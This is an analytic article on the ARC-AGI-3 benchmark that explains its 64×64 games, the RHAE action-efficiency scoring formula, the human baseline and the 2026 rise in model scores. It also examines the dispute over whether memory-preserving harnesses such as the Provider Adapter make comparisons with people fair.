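Each ARC-AGI-3 game uses a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers again tried to rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerated some luck in the tutorials.

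The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). Another 55 games are semi-private and 55 are fully private. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The foundation reversed the balance to make it harder to practise for the hidden games. It also made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

Another advantage of games over puzzles is that they leave a record of how the player learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models, which show every move alongside the model's reasoning.

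### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* the number the AI used. Then:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

An unfinished level scores zero. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions:

| Actions the AI used | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, cut to 1.15 | 132% |
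| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% |

(The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15, which makes it 132%.)

On the official leaderboard, the organisers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes scores at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. If a game has *n* levels and the player finishes the first *k*, then:

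game score = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), Σ (l × score on level l) / (1 + … + n) ]

The final score is the average over all games. In a game with five levels, level 3 is worth 3/15 of the total, or 20 percentage points. An AI that took 40 actions on it instead of 20 would get 5 of those points. The first term in the formula stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. But a player that finishes every level can make up for a slow one by being fast on others, so it can score 100% without matching people on every level.

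Models that play very differently can get the same low score. A model that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people would score 7.8%, and a model that played the first level or two well and then got stuck might score the same.

RHAE counts the actions a player uses to learn the rules together with those used to apply them. Suppose a level has a baseline of 40 actions and a shortest solution of 30. A player who works out the rules in two actions, then takes a roundabout route of 46, scores 69%. A slower learner who needs 15 actions to work out the rules, then takes the shortest route, scores higher, at 79%. The foundation estimates the shortest possible solution to each game, so it could roughly separate the two kinds of actions, but the official score doesn't.

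The paper says action efficiency stands in for data, time, computing and risk, but a model's reasoning and tool use also don't count as actions. If a model writes a copy of the game in code and tries a thousand moves there, only its moves in the real game count. RHAE is therefore a reasonable measure of how much evidence a player needs, but a poor measure of how much computing it needs. Restarting a level does count as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes.

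### The human baseline

Ten members of the public in San Francisco tried each game for the first time. For each level, the organisers ranked everyone who finished by number of actions and took the median, or the higher of the middle two counts. They kept a game only if at least two people had finished all of it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and it has the same weakness as the similar claim about ARC-AGI-2.

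An average person scores far below 100% because people who get stuck don't affect the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official records of play to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low estimate, but the way the baseline works would put the average below 100% anyway.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

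At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.50% on the semi-private games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder.

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter runs, because a model that efficient with the Standard harness would have scored far more than 62.7%.

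Faisal reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The table puts them next to the earlier scores.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
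| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A lot of news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also makes this comparison, but points out that the scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, an eightfold rise in under two months.

Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on these games with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. According to ARC Prize, its June entry was a small open model that played by writing and running Python. The system that Frieder describes had nine hours on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final score. Its agents test hypotheses in short bursts of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed, the ideas they have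 ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system doesn't train on the test games, so it keeps what it learns about a game only in those files or in the model's current context.

### The dispute over memory

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said it would test every model with the same short prompt, no tools and no special harness. It wanted to measure how well models handle tasks nobody has prepared them for, and a harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen. It lists results obtained with these harnesses on a separate leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

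OpenAI objected that the official set-up handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the set-up discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also began to drop the oldest messages. That limit holds about 42 grids if each cell takes up one character, but people need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, from a record that might not go back to the start of the level.

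OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, and they contain no advice about games.

Chollet largely accepted this. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he allowed settings that every customer can use and that weren't made for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model runs with different settings, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

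Other harnesses do much more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against earlier events in the game, and use it to plan their moves. Claude models scored 99% this way and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. NVIDIA says its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three more systems at 99% or above on the public games, one of which cost only $400 to run. But the public games are the easy ones, and anyone designing a harness can play them first.

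### The model or the model with its memory

The best argument for the Standard harness is that it treats every company's model alike. It is also fair to expect a general intelligence to take notes. Someone with a bad memory can still learn a game by writing down what matters, and a model that can't do this lacks a useful skill. Models seem to differ a lot in this skill. Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points without its adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than both with the Standard harness.

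On the other hand, the people in San Francisco could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A learner has to build on what it has already worked out, and it is odd to measure how fast something learns while repeatedly making it forget. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game that it hadn't worked out itself. The adapter score therefore seems better for comparing models with people, while the Standard score is a better measure of how well a model manages with its own notes. Neither score measures a model on its own, because even the Standard harness determines what the model sees and how much of it.

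How the adapter helps is less clear. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of the game. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes, because its headline result combines preserved reasoning with the fuller record.

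Better memory also made the model cheaper to run. Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best Standard result. If each run covered all 55 semi-private games once, that is about $340 and $475 per game. Human testers got through about nine games per session for a fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved, so they cost around $20 per game at most. Astra was therefore far more expensive than people, although it needed fewer actions.

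### What near-perfect scores mean for Chollet's claim

In March, the foundation said ARC-AGI-3 would be beaten when an AI matched human action efficiency on private games it had not seen before. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra did this on the semi-private games within six months. The launch paper had said that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" leading to paradigm-shifting innovation were still far off. The games don't test innovation, but the adaptation came much sooner than the paper suggested. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns to handle new environments.

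RHAE comes closer than any earlier ARC score to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it, because it counts how much experience the player needs inside the game. Like those scores, though, it doesn't account for what the player already knew, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look like a fast learner. The foundation wants to report only systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't check this for a commercial model. At least one contest system had such preparation, since Frieder's team used reinforcement learning on recordings of its own agents.

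There is no published evidence that Astra trained on lookalike games, and the hidden games' unfamiliar mechanics would make such training less useful. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up, and used them to keep track of the game and plan. We would hope to see this from a player that was learning the game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, also found this impressive, but said the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are harder to check.

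His caution seems right. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the rules, but can assume that there are rules, that they stay the same and that the game can be won. The screen also shows when the player has finished a level. A new job or scientific problem often comes with none of these assurances.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers now think AI lacks the ability to come up with genuinely new ideas, which they call the "invention gap". In their view, AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them, and proofs such as that of the Riemann hypothesis draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3. They plan to test for the invention gap with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed because no contest entry has scored 100%.
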